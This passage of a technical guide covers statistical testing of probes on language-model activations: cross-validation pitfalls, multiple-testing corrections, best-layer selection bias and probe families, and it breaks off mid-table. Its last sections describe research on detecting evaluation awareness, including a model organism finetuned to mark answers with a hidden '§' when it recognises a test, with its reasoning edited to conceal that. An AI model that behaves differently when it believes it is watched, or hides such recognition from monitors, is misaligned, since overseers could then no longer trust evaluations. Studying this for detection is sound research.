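The binomial test treats each classification as a coin flip. If a fixed probe is useless, it has about a 50% chance of correctly classifying each of 200 new customers, half of whom have a loan. The test gives the probability that such a probe would get at least the observed number right. For 200 cases, Mari, Ali and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* that accuracy must exceed 56% to be significant at the 5% level and 58% at the 1% level.

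Cross-validation breaks the assumption that predictions are independent, like coin flips. In five-fold cross-validation, any two of the five probes share most of their training customers, so their mistakes are related. Schreiber and Krekelberg measured the effect on 1,000 simulated experiments containing only noise, each with 15 blocks per condition. They trained a linear classifier on all but one block of each condition, tested it on the two held-out blocks, and repeated this until every block had been in the test set once. Average accuracy was 50%, but single experiments often reached 60% to 70%.

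They then applied a binomial test at the 5% level, treating the 15 test rounds as coin flips. None of the 1,000 experiments was significant. Next they tested every block ten times, pairing it with a different block from the other condition each time, and counted 150 coin flips. Now 16% of the experiments were significant. The data contained no more independent evidence than before, so the result depended on how often the researchers reused the blocks. A t-test on the accuracies from the different rounds gave more than 5% false positives even with a single pass through the data, and the rate rose with more passes.

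Hebart, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, therefore restrict the binomial test to cases where no data are reused for training and testing. But they accept t-tests on the mean accuracy of a group of people when each person is analysed separately. The equivalent for probes would be to finetune several models, each on its own set of invented customers, and test the mean of their scores, with one score per model.

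A group test must compare mean accuracy with chance, not with the cut-off for a single person. Mari and colleagues trained classifiers on brain recordings to tell whether a person was looking at a picture of someone in pain. Cross-validated accuracy was 61% for scenes and 67% for faces. When 27 participants returned at least six weeks later, mean accuracy on the new recordings was 50% for scenes and 53% for faces. The researchers had chosen the classifier's inputs by cross-validated accuracy, which may partly explain the drop.

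They concluded that the classifiers did not exceed chance, but they had compared the mean accuracy over 27 people with cut-offs of about 56% and 57%, which apply to a single person's accuracy. Mean AUC in the new recordings was 0.55 for both kinds of picture, which is about four standard errors or more above 0.5, given the reported standard deviations. The classifiers were therefore probably detecting a real signal, though it was far too weak to make them useful.

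### t-tests over repeated random splits

Li and Kim (2026) used a similar t-test in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, where they fitted probes to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. Each probe's direction was the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. For a typical dataset of 2,000 sentences, they fitted the probe to a random 1,600, tested it on the other 400, and repeated this 100 times. They then compared the accuracies with those of probes fitted to shuffled labels, correcting the t-test for multiple tests. To count as a success, a probe also needed a mean accuracy at least five percentage points above the mean with shuffled labels.

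The t-test shares the fault that Schreiber and Krekelberg found. Two random sets of 1,600 sentences out of 2,000 have 1,280 in common on average, so the 100 runs are far from independent. By a rough calculation, a useless probe's accuracy on one set of 2,000 sentences can easily be a percentage point above or below 50%, even averaged over many splits, because of which sentences are in the set. With 100 real and 100 shuffled runs, the t-test's standard error is about a third of a point, so it would often find such a deviation significant. More runs would make p even smaller, although the data would still be the same 2,000 sentences.

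The five-point margin protects the study's results from chance deviations. Li and Kim based it on a control in which they probed the token just before the point where a sentence becomes ungrammatical. There, the probes' accuracy was between 2.6 points below and 1.7 points above the shuffled-label level. With 2,000 sentences, five points is more than four times the standard deviation of a useless probe's accuracy. The margin is less safe for their smallest dataset, which has only 190 sentences, because the standard deviation there is about 3.6 points and every run that tests on the whole dataset uses the same sentences.

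Repeated splits are fine and make the average score more stable. The correct test uses the average over all splits as its single test statistic and recomputes it for every shuffle of the labels. Zhao did this with 20 fixed splits.

### Accuracy compared with direct tests of a group difference

If the only question is whether the activations carry information about a field, fitting a probe may not be the most sensitive way to answer it. A location test compares the mean activation of borrowers with that of non-borrowers directly. The classic example is Hotelling's test, with the statistic

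T² ∝ (x̄₁ − x̄₀)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₀)

where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the two mean vectors and Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix of the activations within the groups. A permutation test can supply the p-value, as it does for AUC.

*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017) compared location tests, which check whether two groups have different means, with tests based on classification accuracy. Most of the simulations had 40 cases with 23 measurements each and two groups with different means. The location tests usually detected the difference more often, especially versions that simplify the covariance matrix. The pattern was the same in brain scans of about 200 people who heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. The location test identified 1,232 brain regions that responded differently to the two kinds of sound, and the accuracy test identified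 441, with 399 regions in common.

Accuracy tests lose power partly because accuracy is a coarse measure. With 40 cases it can take only 41 values, and a barely correct prediction counts as much as one that is correct by a wide margin. Holding out data for testing also leaves fewer cases for fitting. The comparison favoured location tests in one respect, since a difference in means is what they are designed to detect.

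Rosenblatt and colleagues also calculated that, for very large samples, an accuracy test needs at least 2π, or about 6.3, times as many cases as Hotelling's test to reach the same power. They deduced this from a 2016 draft by Ramdas and others, which analysed a linear classifier trained on half the data and tested on the other half. The later version, by Kim and colleagues, puts the accuracy test's relative efficiency at 1/√π, or 0.564, which means it needs only about 1.8 times as many cases when the number of dimensions is fixed. The figure of 6.3 is therefore probably too high even for the setting it describes.

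That setting resembles probing in some ways. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of cases, and a probe on 4,096 numbers trained on a few hundred customers also has many dimensions relative to its number of cases. The two classes have normally distributed activations that differ only in their means, a reasonable first approximation for a yes-or-no field that a linear probe can detect. The signal is also weak enough that accuracy is close to chance. The result is less relevant when a probe is right 90% of the time, because any sensible test would then find the signal.

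Using AUC instead of accuracy avoids part of the loss. If the loan probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.58 corresponds to an accuracy of about 55.7% at the best threshold. That accuracy has a z of 1.6, compared with 1.95 for the AUC, and falls just short of the 56% cut-off. The AUC test is the Mann-Whitney test, also called Wilcoxon's rank-sum test. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite an efficiency of only 1.04 for the t-test relative to it. Most of the remaining loss comes from splitting the data.

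The split between training and test data also affects how often a real difference is detected. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, with 200 cases per group and a weak signal, the linear classifier detected the difference 22% of the time when half the data went to training. This fell to 16% with the common 80/20 split and to 10% with 90/10. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* likewise found that repeatedly splitting the data in half gave the most power, despite slightly lower accuracy. A company testing for a weak signal should therefore keep a large test set, even if the probe would score a little higher with more training data.

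Location tests also have problems with activations. The covariance matrix of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred customers, so Hotelling's test needs one of the simplified versions. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' simulations, those versions worked best when the groups differed along directions in which the data varied a lot, and they could miss a difference along a direction with little variation. A fact learned in finetuning could well lie along such a direction. Neither location tests nor accuracy tests were clearly better overall in the simulations.

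A location test also cannot replace a probe when the aim is to build a detector. Rosenblatt and colleagues accept this for brain-computer interfaces and medical diagnosis, where the question is whether a particular predictor works. For the customer records, a location test on customers' average activations is a useful addition to a probe whose AUC is close to 0.5, because it doesn't require setting any customers aside. A significant result would still need the same comparison with the base model.

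## Testing several fields, layers and probes at once

At a 5% significance level, a single test of a useless probe gives a false finding one time in 20. If the model learned none of the six fields in the customer records and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one test is significant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that for 100 such tests the probability is 99.4%, with five false findings expected. Trying several layers or settings for each probe creates the same problem, and readers may not notice because studies often report only the best result.

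### Error rates for a group of tests

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a group of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no findings. If no effect is real, every finding is false and the two rates are equal. They differ when some effects are real. For example, a study that correctly detects 19 fields and wrongly reports a twentieth has made a family-wise error, although only 5% of its findings are false.

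The group should include every test that could have led to a claim, even if the company leaves some of the results out of its report.

Suppose the six gains over the base model have the p-values below. The other columns give the limit with which each of three procedures compares that p-value, with the error rate set at 5%:

| Field | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
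| Premium | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Occupation | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Year of birth | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Loan | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Country | 0.041 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Sex | 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Fields kept | | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With N tests and an error rate of α, the procedures work as follows:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with α/N. Only premium and occupation pass.
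- Holm sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with α/(N + 1 − i), and stops at the first failure. It also keeps year of birth, then stops at the loan.
- Benjamini-Hochberg finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iα/N, and keeps that field and all those with smaller p-values. Country just passes, so it keeps five fields.

Bonferroni and Holm both limit the family-wise error rate, regardless of how the tests are related. Holm never declares fewer fields significant than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, provided the tests are independent or positively related.

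Holm is better for a claim about a particular field, such as "the model learned when customers were born", because readers will take each claim on its own. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening, if the company will retest the fields on new customers and can tolerate a few false leads. The country field's p-value of 0.041 passes Benjamini-Hochberg only because four other fields also have low p-values. If the other five fields all had p-values of 0.20, country's would have to be at most 0.0083 to pass.

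*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 37 models recognise evaluations. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 381 of the 666 differences in AUC between pairs of models remained significant. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about 19 of those could be false. That hardly matters for the overall result, but relying on any single pair would be risky.

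Permutation tests need enough shuffles to reach these stricter limits. The smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(1 + B), so Bonferroni with six fields requires at least 119 shuffles. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a limit of 0.01/120 for its 120 tests, which would require at least 11,999. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of removing a chosen direction from the activations with that of removing 500 random ones, and applies Holm to eight such tests. All eight corrected p-values were at most 0.02, close to the smallest possible value of about 0.016.

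These procedures cannot fix p-values that were already wrong, such as those Li and Kim computed with t-tests over overlapping splits and then corrected with Holm's method.

### The max-statistic test

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when tests are strongly correlated. If six probes always gave the same result, there would effectively be one test, but Bonferroni would still require a p-value of 0.0083. A permutation method by Westfall and Young avoids this by measuring how large the largest of the six test statistics tends to be when there is no real effect. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain scans, explains that this works because at least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest statistic exceeds the threshold, so the null distribution of that statistic gives the right threshold for every test.

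For the customer records, the steps are:

1. Convert each field's score to a z-score by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the standard deviation at chance. Otherwise premium, with a standard deviation of 0.07, would produce the largest value too often.
2. Shuffle the records among the customers, so that each customer receives all six labels of another customer.
3. Recompute the six z-scores and record the largest.
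4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. A field's corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the largest z-score is at least as high as the field's real one, with 1 added to both counts as before.

Moving the six labels together preserves the relations between fields, such as lawyers being more likely to have a premium subscription. Shuffling each field separately would destroy those relations. To test gains over the base model, the company would keep the labels fixed and swap a customer's finetuned and base ranks in all six fields at once.

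*Permutation inference for the general linear model* also describes a version that records the smallest p-value instead of the largest statistic. This is useful when the null distributions differ in shape, as they may for AUC and R². *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) shows that, in the limit, the method's threshold does as well as an ideal one that a researcher could set only by knowing how the tests depend on each other.

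The advantage over Bonferroni is negligible with six nearly independent fields, because both methods require a z-score of about 2.39. The advantage is much larger for tests on neighbouring layers, because their activations are similar.

A study can also report both the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate. *SARS-CoV-2 is associated with changes in brain structure in UK Biobank* relied mainly on the false discovery rate, but always stated which results also passed the family-wise test. For that test, it applied each of 10,000 shuffles to all its brain measures at once and recorded the largest absolute z-score from each shuffle. The company could also report both error rates for its fields.

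### How many fields the probes detect

Sometimes the question is how many fields the probes detect. Dror and colleagues consider the same question for language-processing algorithms: on how many datasets is one algorithm better than another? Researchers often count the datasets with a p-value below 0.05, but this count has no guarantee against overstating the number. The partial conjunction test provides one. Its null hypothesis for a number u is that fewer than u of the N effects are real. If p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest p-value, the p-value for this hypothesis is

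p(u of N) = (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

The company starts at u = 1 and increases u until the test fails. For the six fields, the p-values at u = 1 to 4 are 0.006, 0.040, 0.048 and 0.090. The test fails at u = 4, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the probes detect at least three fields. This number always equals the number of fields that Holm's method keeps.

Another version combines the p-values by Fisher's method:

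p(u of N) = P(χ² ≥ −2 × the sum of ln p₍ᵢ₎ from i = u to N)

where χ² has 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. For the six fields it gives 0.011 at u = 4, 0.048 at u = 5 and 0.20 at u = 6, so the count rises to five. Fisher's method can detect several weak effects that would each fail alone. Dror and colleagues compared two grammar parsers on seven kinds of text. Two p-values were below 0.05 and the other five were between 0.08 and 0.17. Holm identified one kind of text on which the first parser was better, while Fisher's method put the number at five or more. It cannot name the five, however, so it cannot support a claim about a particular field.

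Fisher's version also requires independent tests. In a simulation of 100 tests with no real effects and moderate correlations among about two thirds of the tests, it wrongly reported at least one effect 23.4% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the first version and 94.3% for counting p-values below 0.05. Dror and colleagues treat datasets that share samples as dependent. All six fields use the same 200 customers, so the first version is the safe choice. A company that assigned every field at random, independently of the others, could reasonably use Fisher's version.

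### The best of many layers

Choosing the best layer by its test score can make a useless probe look successful. For the loan field, the standard deviation of AUC at chance is 0.041. If 30 layers gave independent results and none contained any information about loans, the highest AUC would still average about 0.58. The loan probe's AUC of 0.58 was significant for a layer chosen in advance, but it would be expected by chance for the best of 30 independent layers.

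Results from real layers are correlated. If the correlation between any two layers' results were 0.9, the best of 30 useless probes would average about 0.53. Trying three token positions and two probe settings at each of the 30 layers raises the number of versions to 180, and the best of 180 useless probes would average about 0.61 if they were independent.

Published estimates of the resulting inflation vary widely. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tried 12 layers per model. The best layer's accuracy was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the accuracy at layers chosen on other data.

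Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a larger effect in models trained on recordings of brain activity. They defined the selection penalty as

penalty = highest test score of any layer − test score of the layer with the best validation score

The penalty averaged 0.034 over 36 comparisons and reached 0.191 in one. In nine of them, choosing by validation score reversed the conclusion about whether an inner layer was better than the output layer. The penalty can never be negative, and it also reflects real differences between the validation and test data. In one benchmark, for example, the validation data came from two people and the test data from two others. The average is therefore an upper estimate of how much luck contributed.

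Nayan and colleagues report the best layer's AUC and the mean AUC over layers for 36 versions of open models. They trained their probes on contrasting pairs of prompts and tested them on questions about whether a model is under evaluation or in use. By my calculation from their table, the best layer's AUC averages 0.73 and the mean over layers averages 0.53. The mean is below 0.5 in 12 of the 36 versions.

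The paper interprets a large gap between the mean score and the best layer's score as a sign that the signal is concentrated in a few layers. Picking the best of many layers could also produce such a gap. A mean near 0.5 with a best layer of 0.73 implies that many other layers score well below 0.5, and when scores vary that widely, the highest will be high even if the probe directions have little to do with evaluation. Chance variation in the test questions is a less likely explanation, because even with only 100 questions, the best of 30 independent layers would average only about 0.62.

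A concentrated signal should peak at roughly the same layer on different test sets. Nayan and colleagues also tested ten of the models on a second dataset, which separates the format of a prompt from its purpose. The best layer was the same on both datasets for two models, differed by one layer for another, and differed by 20 or more for four. For those four at least, the best layer is poor evidence of where the model represents evaluation.

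### Choosing the layer without the test data

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer using validation customers, who are in neither the training nor the test set, and score only that layer on the test customers. Cross-validation within the training set also works and doesn't require a separate group. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cross-validation to choose among 32 layers and keeps paired examples in the same fold. The company would likewise keep each customer's five prompts in the same fold.

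The validation data should contain only what would be available in real use. Mishra and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the layer for their probes of medical statements, and measured the gap in AUC between textbook prose and other styles of writing. The gap was 0.095 with the best layer for each style and 0.080 with one layer chosen for its average over all four styles. It was 0.160 when they chose the layer on textbook prose alone, which is the relevant figure for a detector that will be used on unfamiliar styles.

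A probe's significant result on a test set is not independent evidence if the study used that result to choose the probe's layer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes on answers to questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. According to the main text, they chose each probe's layer by its AUC on validation questions and used the same layer on all three test sets. According to an appendix, however, they considered only layers with a significant result on the TriviaQA test set, which guarantees that every chosen probe is significant there. This filter probably had little effect on the AUCs of the strongest probes, and it did not use the other two test sets.

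In the same study, the non-linear probes' AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.08 between the TriviaQA validation and test sets. The test set has at most one correct and one wrong answer per question, while the validation set can have many, and this difference is a more likely cause of the drop than choosing the best layer. The best linear probes' AUC fell by almost as much, even though their layer was the only thing the researchers chose on validation data.

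### Nested cross-validation

When there are too few customers for a separate test set, the company can use nested cross-validation to choose a layer and estimate the score. In the outer loop, it holds out one part of the customers at a time. It runs an inner cross-validation on the remaining customers to pick the layer and settings, refits the chosen probe on all of them, and scores it once on the held-out part.

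Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed why the second loop is necessary. They simulated datasets of 40 cases in two equal classes, with 6,000 measurements per case and no difference between the classes. For each dataset, they tuned a classifier to minimise its cross-validated error and then measured its true error on 20,000 new cases:

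| Classifier | Cross-validated error after tuning | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% |

For the first classifier, which assigns each case to the class with the nearer average, the estimated error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. Nested cross-validation gave an average of 54.2%, which is slightly pessimistic. This is probably because holding out one case leaves its class with 19 training cases against 20 in the other, which biases the classifier towards the wrong answer. Holding out equal numbers from each class avoids this. Varma and Simon instead attribute the pessimism to training on 39 cases rather than 40, but one more case cannot help when there is nothing to learn.

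Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied the method to a probe that predicts, before a model starts writing, whether it will solve a programming task. In each of 50 random splits of 444 tasks, an inner five-fold cross-validation chose among eight layers and five strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large probe weights. The average test AUC was 0.881. This average measures the whole procedure rather than a probe at one layer, because the inner loop chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight. The choice of layer mattered little, since the eight layers had cross-validated AUCs between 0.873 and 0.878.

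Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008, but this covers only the variation between overlapping splits. With 178 solved and 266 unsolved tasks, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is closer to ±0.035.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes that choosing settings did not inflate its results, because ordinary cross-validation differed from nested cross-validation by only +0.005 in AUC on one model and −0.026 on another. However, the ordinary version used a fixed number of dimensions instead of the best-scoring number, so the comparison did not measure the inflation from picking the best score.

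### Repeating the selection in every shuffle

The third remedy is to select the best layer in the shuffled data as well as in the real data. For each shuffle of the test customers' labels, the company computes the AUC at all 30 layers and records the highest. The best layer's real AUC is significant only if it exceeds nearly all of these values. This is the max-statistic test with layers in place of fields. To test fields and layers together, the company can record the largest z-score over all 180 combinations for each shuffle. As in the single-field test, the probes need refitting only if the same customers are used to both train and test them.

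*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied this test to Mistral-7B. The study correlated differences between demographic groups' survey answers with differences between the model's activations for those groups. It did this for six pairs of attributes, such as age and political party, at each of 1,024 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. Depending on the pair, the highest correlation among the heads was 0.45 to 0.74. With the groups shuffled, the highest correlation still averaged 0.21 to 0.32, and its 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.46.

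All six real results were above these limits. The corrected p-values were below 0.0005 for four pairs of attributes, 0.0025 for race and political ideology, and 0.0155 for race and religion. These values are corrected for the choice among heads but not for testing six pairs. All six results would remain significant under a Holm correction for the six tests, but race and religion would not under a Bonferroni correction.

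Correcting the p-value for selection still leaves the score too high. Robbani therefore also used two methods that choose the head on some of the data and measure the correlation on the rest. For age and party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The choice of head was also unstable for race and religion, where no head ranked first in more than 22 of 200 random splits.

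Finding out which layers contain a signal does not require picking the best one. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) runs a Mann-Whitney test at every layer and applies Benjamini-Hochberg across the layers of each model. The same approach would give the company a list of layers for each field, and on average about 5% of the listed layers may be false findings.

These corrections address only false positives that arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which an uncorrected analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon. The paper reports that, in a language model with random weights, both an uncorrected correlation analysis and a probe gave nominally significant results for the sentiment of a text. Correcting for the number of tests may remove the false correlations, but the probe's result could well remain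 significant, because even random weights produce activations that depend on the words. Only a comparison with another model or with the text itself would show that training had contributed nothing.

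## Kinds of probe and what each can miss

So far, almost every customer probe has been a logistic classifier on one activation per prompt. Other kinds of probe use the activations differently, and one kind can easily detect a field that another misses. The table lists the main families and, for comparison, the model's own yes/no answers, which don't involve a probe.

| Family | What it reads | Training data | Output |
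|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | One activation | Labelled activations | A score |
| Logistic probe | One activation | Labelled activations | A probability |
| Small neural network | One activation | Labelled activations, preferably many | A probability |
| Multi-token or multi-layer probe | Activations from many tokens or layers | Labelled texts | A probability |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | Features that an autoencoder extracts from an activation | Unlabelled activations for the autoencoder, labelled ones for the probe | A probability |
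| Vocabulary readout | One activation | Ordinary text or nothing, without labels | A probability for every token in the vocabulary |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | Questions and answers about the base model's activations | Text |
| Yes/no log-probabilities | The model's output only | None | A difference between two log-probabilities |

### Linear probes and small neural networks

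A difference-of-means probe takes the average activation of the training customers whose answer is yes and subtracts the average for those whose answer is no. This gives a direction w, and the score of a new activation h is w · h. A logistic probe computes a similar score but adjusts w to fit the training labels, which allows it to cancel noise. In a simple example, each activation has two numbers. The first is random noise, plus 1 if the customer has a loan, and the second is the same noise alone. The difference-of-means probe gives the second number zero weight because its average is the same in both groups. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 5, the probe's AUC is about 0.56. A logistic probe can subtract the second number from the first and classify every customer correctly.

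The difference-of-means probe is also prone to false positives, because every average difference between the two training groups becomes part of w. If subscribers in the training data happen to have longer names, the probe partly measures name length.

Logistic probes can pick up irrelevant cues too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained one to separate human writing from ChatGPT's. When they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. In the training data, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space.

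Both linear probes miss a field that the model represents only in combination with another. Suppose one direction in the activations is high for women with a loan and men without one, and low for everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, borrowers and non-borrowers have the same average along that direction, and a linear probe for having a loan scores at chance.

A small neural network can learn such a combination, but it may fail to with training data from only a few hundred customers. It may also learn the task by itself, for example by inferring a customer's sex from the letters of their name. Control tasks are meant to measure this risk.

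### Probes over many tokens or layers

Most probes on a single activation use the last token of the text. If the relevant information appears at another token, they miss it. An attention probe avoids this by reading every token:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v is the direction the probe measures at each token. The score is a weighted average, so an attention probe can miss a property that depends on how two tokens relate. For example, if a prompt mentions two customers, one token may encode that Maria is from Brazil and another that Kenji is from Japan. A weighted average does not generally show whether the two customers come from the same country, unless the model has already computed that comparison.

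A probe that reads more tokens is also more likely to encounter one that reveals the answer. If the text includes the model's reply, a premium probe might just learn to detect the words "as a valued member".

A probe can also take the combined activations of several layers as input. All 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B give 131,072 numbers per token, and a probe trained on only a few hundred customers can easily miss a weak signal among so many. The early layers also contain details, such as the spelling of a name, that a probe on a middle layer might not be able to use.

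### Sparse-autoencoder probes

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one token. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders with about 16,000 to one million features. For each task, they computed every feature's average on the positive and negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most, and fitted a logistic probe to those. This kind of probe is appealing because each feature may have a meaning that people can check.

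A probe that uses an autoencoder's features can miss a property that none of them represents well. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in their French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Facts learned in finetuning, such as fictional customers' loans, are a harder case because an autoencoder trained on the base model is unlikely to have a feature for them.

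False positives are easy to overlook if one trusts a feature's description. A single feature separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The descriptions, which language models write, can also be wrong. One feature that detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

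### Vocabulary readouts

A vocabulary readout translates an activation into words. The oldest version, the logit lens, treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one and applies the vocabulary matrix, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this approach can fail because a middle layer may store a concept along any direction that later layers can use, and only the last layers have to match the vocabulary matrix.

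The Jacobian Lens, a method from 2026, first estimates how a small change in the activation would affect the last layer:

J = mean of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over many texts and all tokens t and t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W × norm(J h))

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, L is the last layer, W is the vocabulary matrix, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The logit lens is the same formula without J. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) contrasts J, which comes directly from the model's derivatives, with the tuned lens, which learns the translation from examples. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), the readout shows what the model could put into words later rather than predicting the next token.

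To test the loan field, the company could add up the probabilities of words such as "loan", "debt" and "mortgage" at the last token of a customer's name. This needs no labels, but it misses anything the chosen words don't cover. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the representations this lens detects play no part in most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, so the lens may miss such facts. The surname Banks might also cause a false positive by raising the probability of "loan" for a customer who doesn't have one.

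Averaging over many texts also hides differences in how later layers process each activation. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes a separate J for each cluster and combines them.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues trained each activation oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification of texts, and predicting the words before or after the tokens that the activations came from. All the training activations came from the base model. They then applied the oracles to finetuned versions of that model without training the oracles further.

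To insert an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, near the start of the network:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Dividing each inserted activation v by its norm |v| puts them all on the same scale, so an oracle of this kind cannot detect any property that affects only an activation's size.

The oracle's false positives come from guessing. Karvonen and colleagues note that it often answers wrongly and was not trained to express uncertainty. It may also reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that text. If asked about a customer called Maria Silva, for example, it could recover her name and guess that she is Brazilian without detecting anything the model learned in finetuning.

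### The model's own yes/no answers

The company can also ask the finetuned model directly whether a customer has a loan, and score the answer as

log P("Yes") − log P("No")

This ranks the customers, and one can compute AUC from the ranking as for a probe. But a model may have learned a fact and still fail to use it in this format. For example, the persona models in Karvonen and colleagues' study answered open questions well but yes-or-no questions barely above chance. For the Llama and Qwen models, the oracle did better on the yes-or-no questions than the finetuned model itself. A model may also have learned to deny such facts.

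The model can score well by guessing, because it may be more inclined to answer yes for some kinds of name. Asking also changes the text, so a model that recalls the loan when asked about it may not have recalled it while drafting a reminder about a phone call.

### Trained and borrowed directions

Two probes of the same family can also differ in where their labels came from. The loan probe trained on other customers uses the field's own labels. The company could instead run pairs of sentences through the base model, such as "The customer is repaying a loan" and "The customer has no debts", take the difference between the mean activations, and apply that direction to the finetuned model. The lie detector of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues was similarly trained on instructed lies and then tested on other kinds.

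A borrowed direction needs no customer labels, and a leak between training and test customers cannot inflate its score, so a high score is good evidence that the model represents the loan. A low score is much harder to interpret, because the model may represent a loan mentioned in the text differently from one it learned about during its own training, or the direction may work only at another layer or token.

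A simple model shows how much a poorly matched direction costs. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, the noise is equal in all directions, and the two groups' averages are d standard deviations apart. A probe at an angle θ to the right direction then has

AUC = Φ(d cos θ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with an AUC of 0.90 in the right direction drops to 0.85 at 35 degrees, 0.74 at 60 degrees and 0.59 at 80 degrees. Tsatsos measured rotations of at most 35 degrees between base and derived models for harmful requests. If finetuning on customer records has a similar effect, rotation alone would not reduce a strong signal to chance, but borrowing a direction for the wrong concept could.

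The remedy is to train a probe on the field's own labels, using the same activations. If this probe detects the field and the borrowed direction does not, the activations contain the information but the direction did not transfer.

### Three families tested on evaluation awareness

In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues compared linear probes, the Jacobian Lens and activation oracles to see whether these methods can detect that a model recognises an evaluation when its written reasoning does not mention it. They used their model that adds a "§" to its answer when it recognises an evaluation.

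This model organism is a version of Qwen3.5-27B that was finetuned twice. The first round used 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models use the marker in this way. The model learned to do the same, but it also reasoned at length about whether to add the marker. The second round therefore used reasoning edited to remove such passages. Afterwards, 3.4% of the model's reasoning texts described the prompt as a test question, compared with 10.1% for the base model, and remarks about the user's intention to test it almost disappeared.

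How often the organism adds the marker depends strongly on what the system prompt tells it. On Triggers, a set of harmful requests with hints of an artificial setting, it added the marker to 4.8% of answers when the prompt only called it an X100 model, and to 87.9% when the prompt also stated that it was being evaluated. When the prompt stated that it was not being evaluated, the rate was below 1% on every benchmark in that comparison.

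All the detection methods were borrowed. The researchers built them on the base model, without marker labels, and applied them to the organism:

- Four of the ten linear probes were differences of means between contrasting prompts, including the 16 pairs from Hua and colleagues. The other six learned from the base model's reasoning to predict a sentence that mentions a test.
- The 22 Jacobian Lens readouts added up the probabilities of words related to evaluation. Some also subtracted those of words related to deployment or of unrelated words.
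- The activation oracle answered whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The researchers scored the difference between the two answers in 18 ways, varying the layer, the wording and the order of the options.

They read activations at 11 points, from the start of the user's message to 16 tokens into the answer. Each family did best just before the model began to reason. The table gives the AUC of each family's best readout there, with 95% intervals:

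| Benchmark | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
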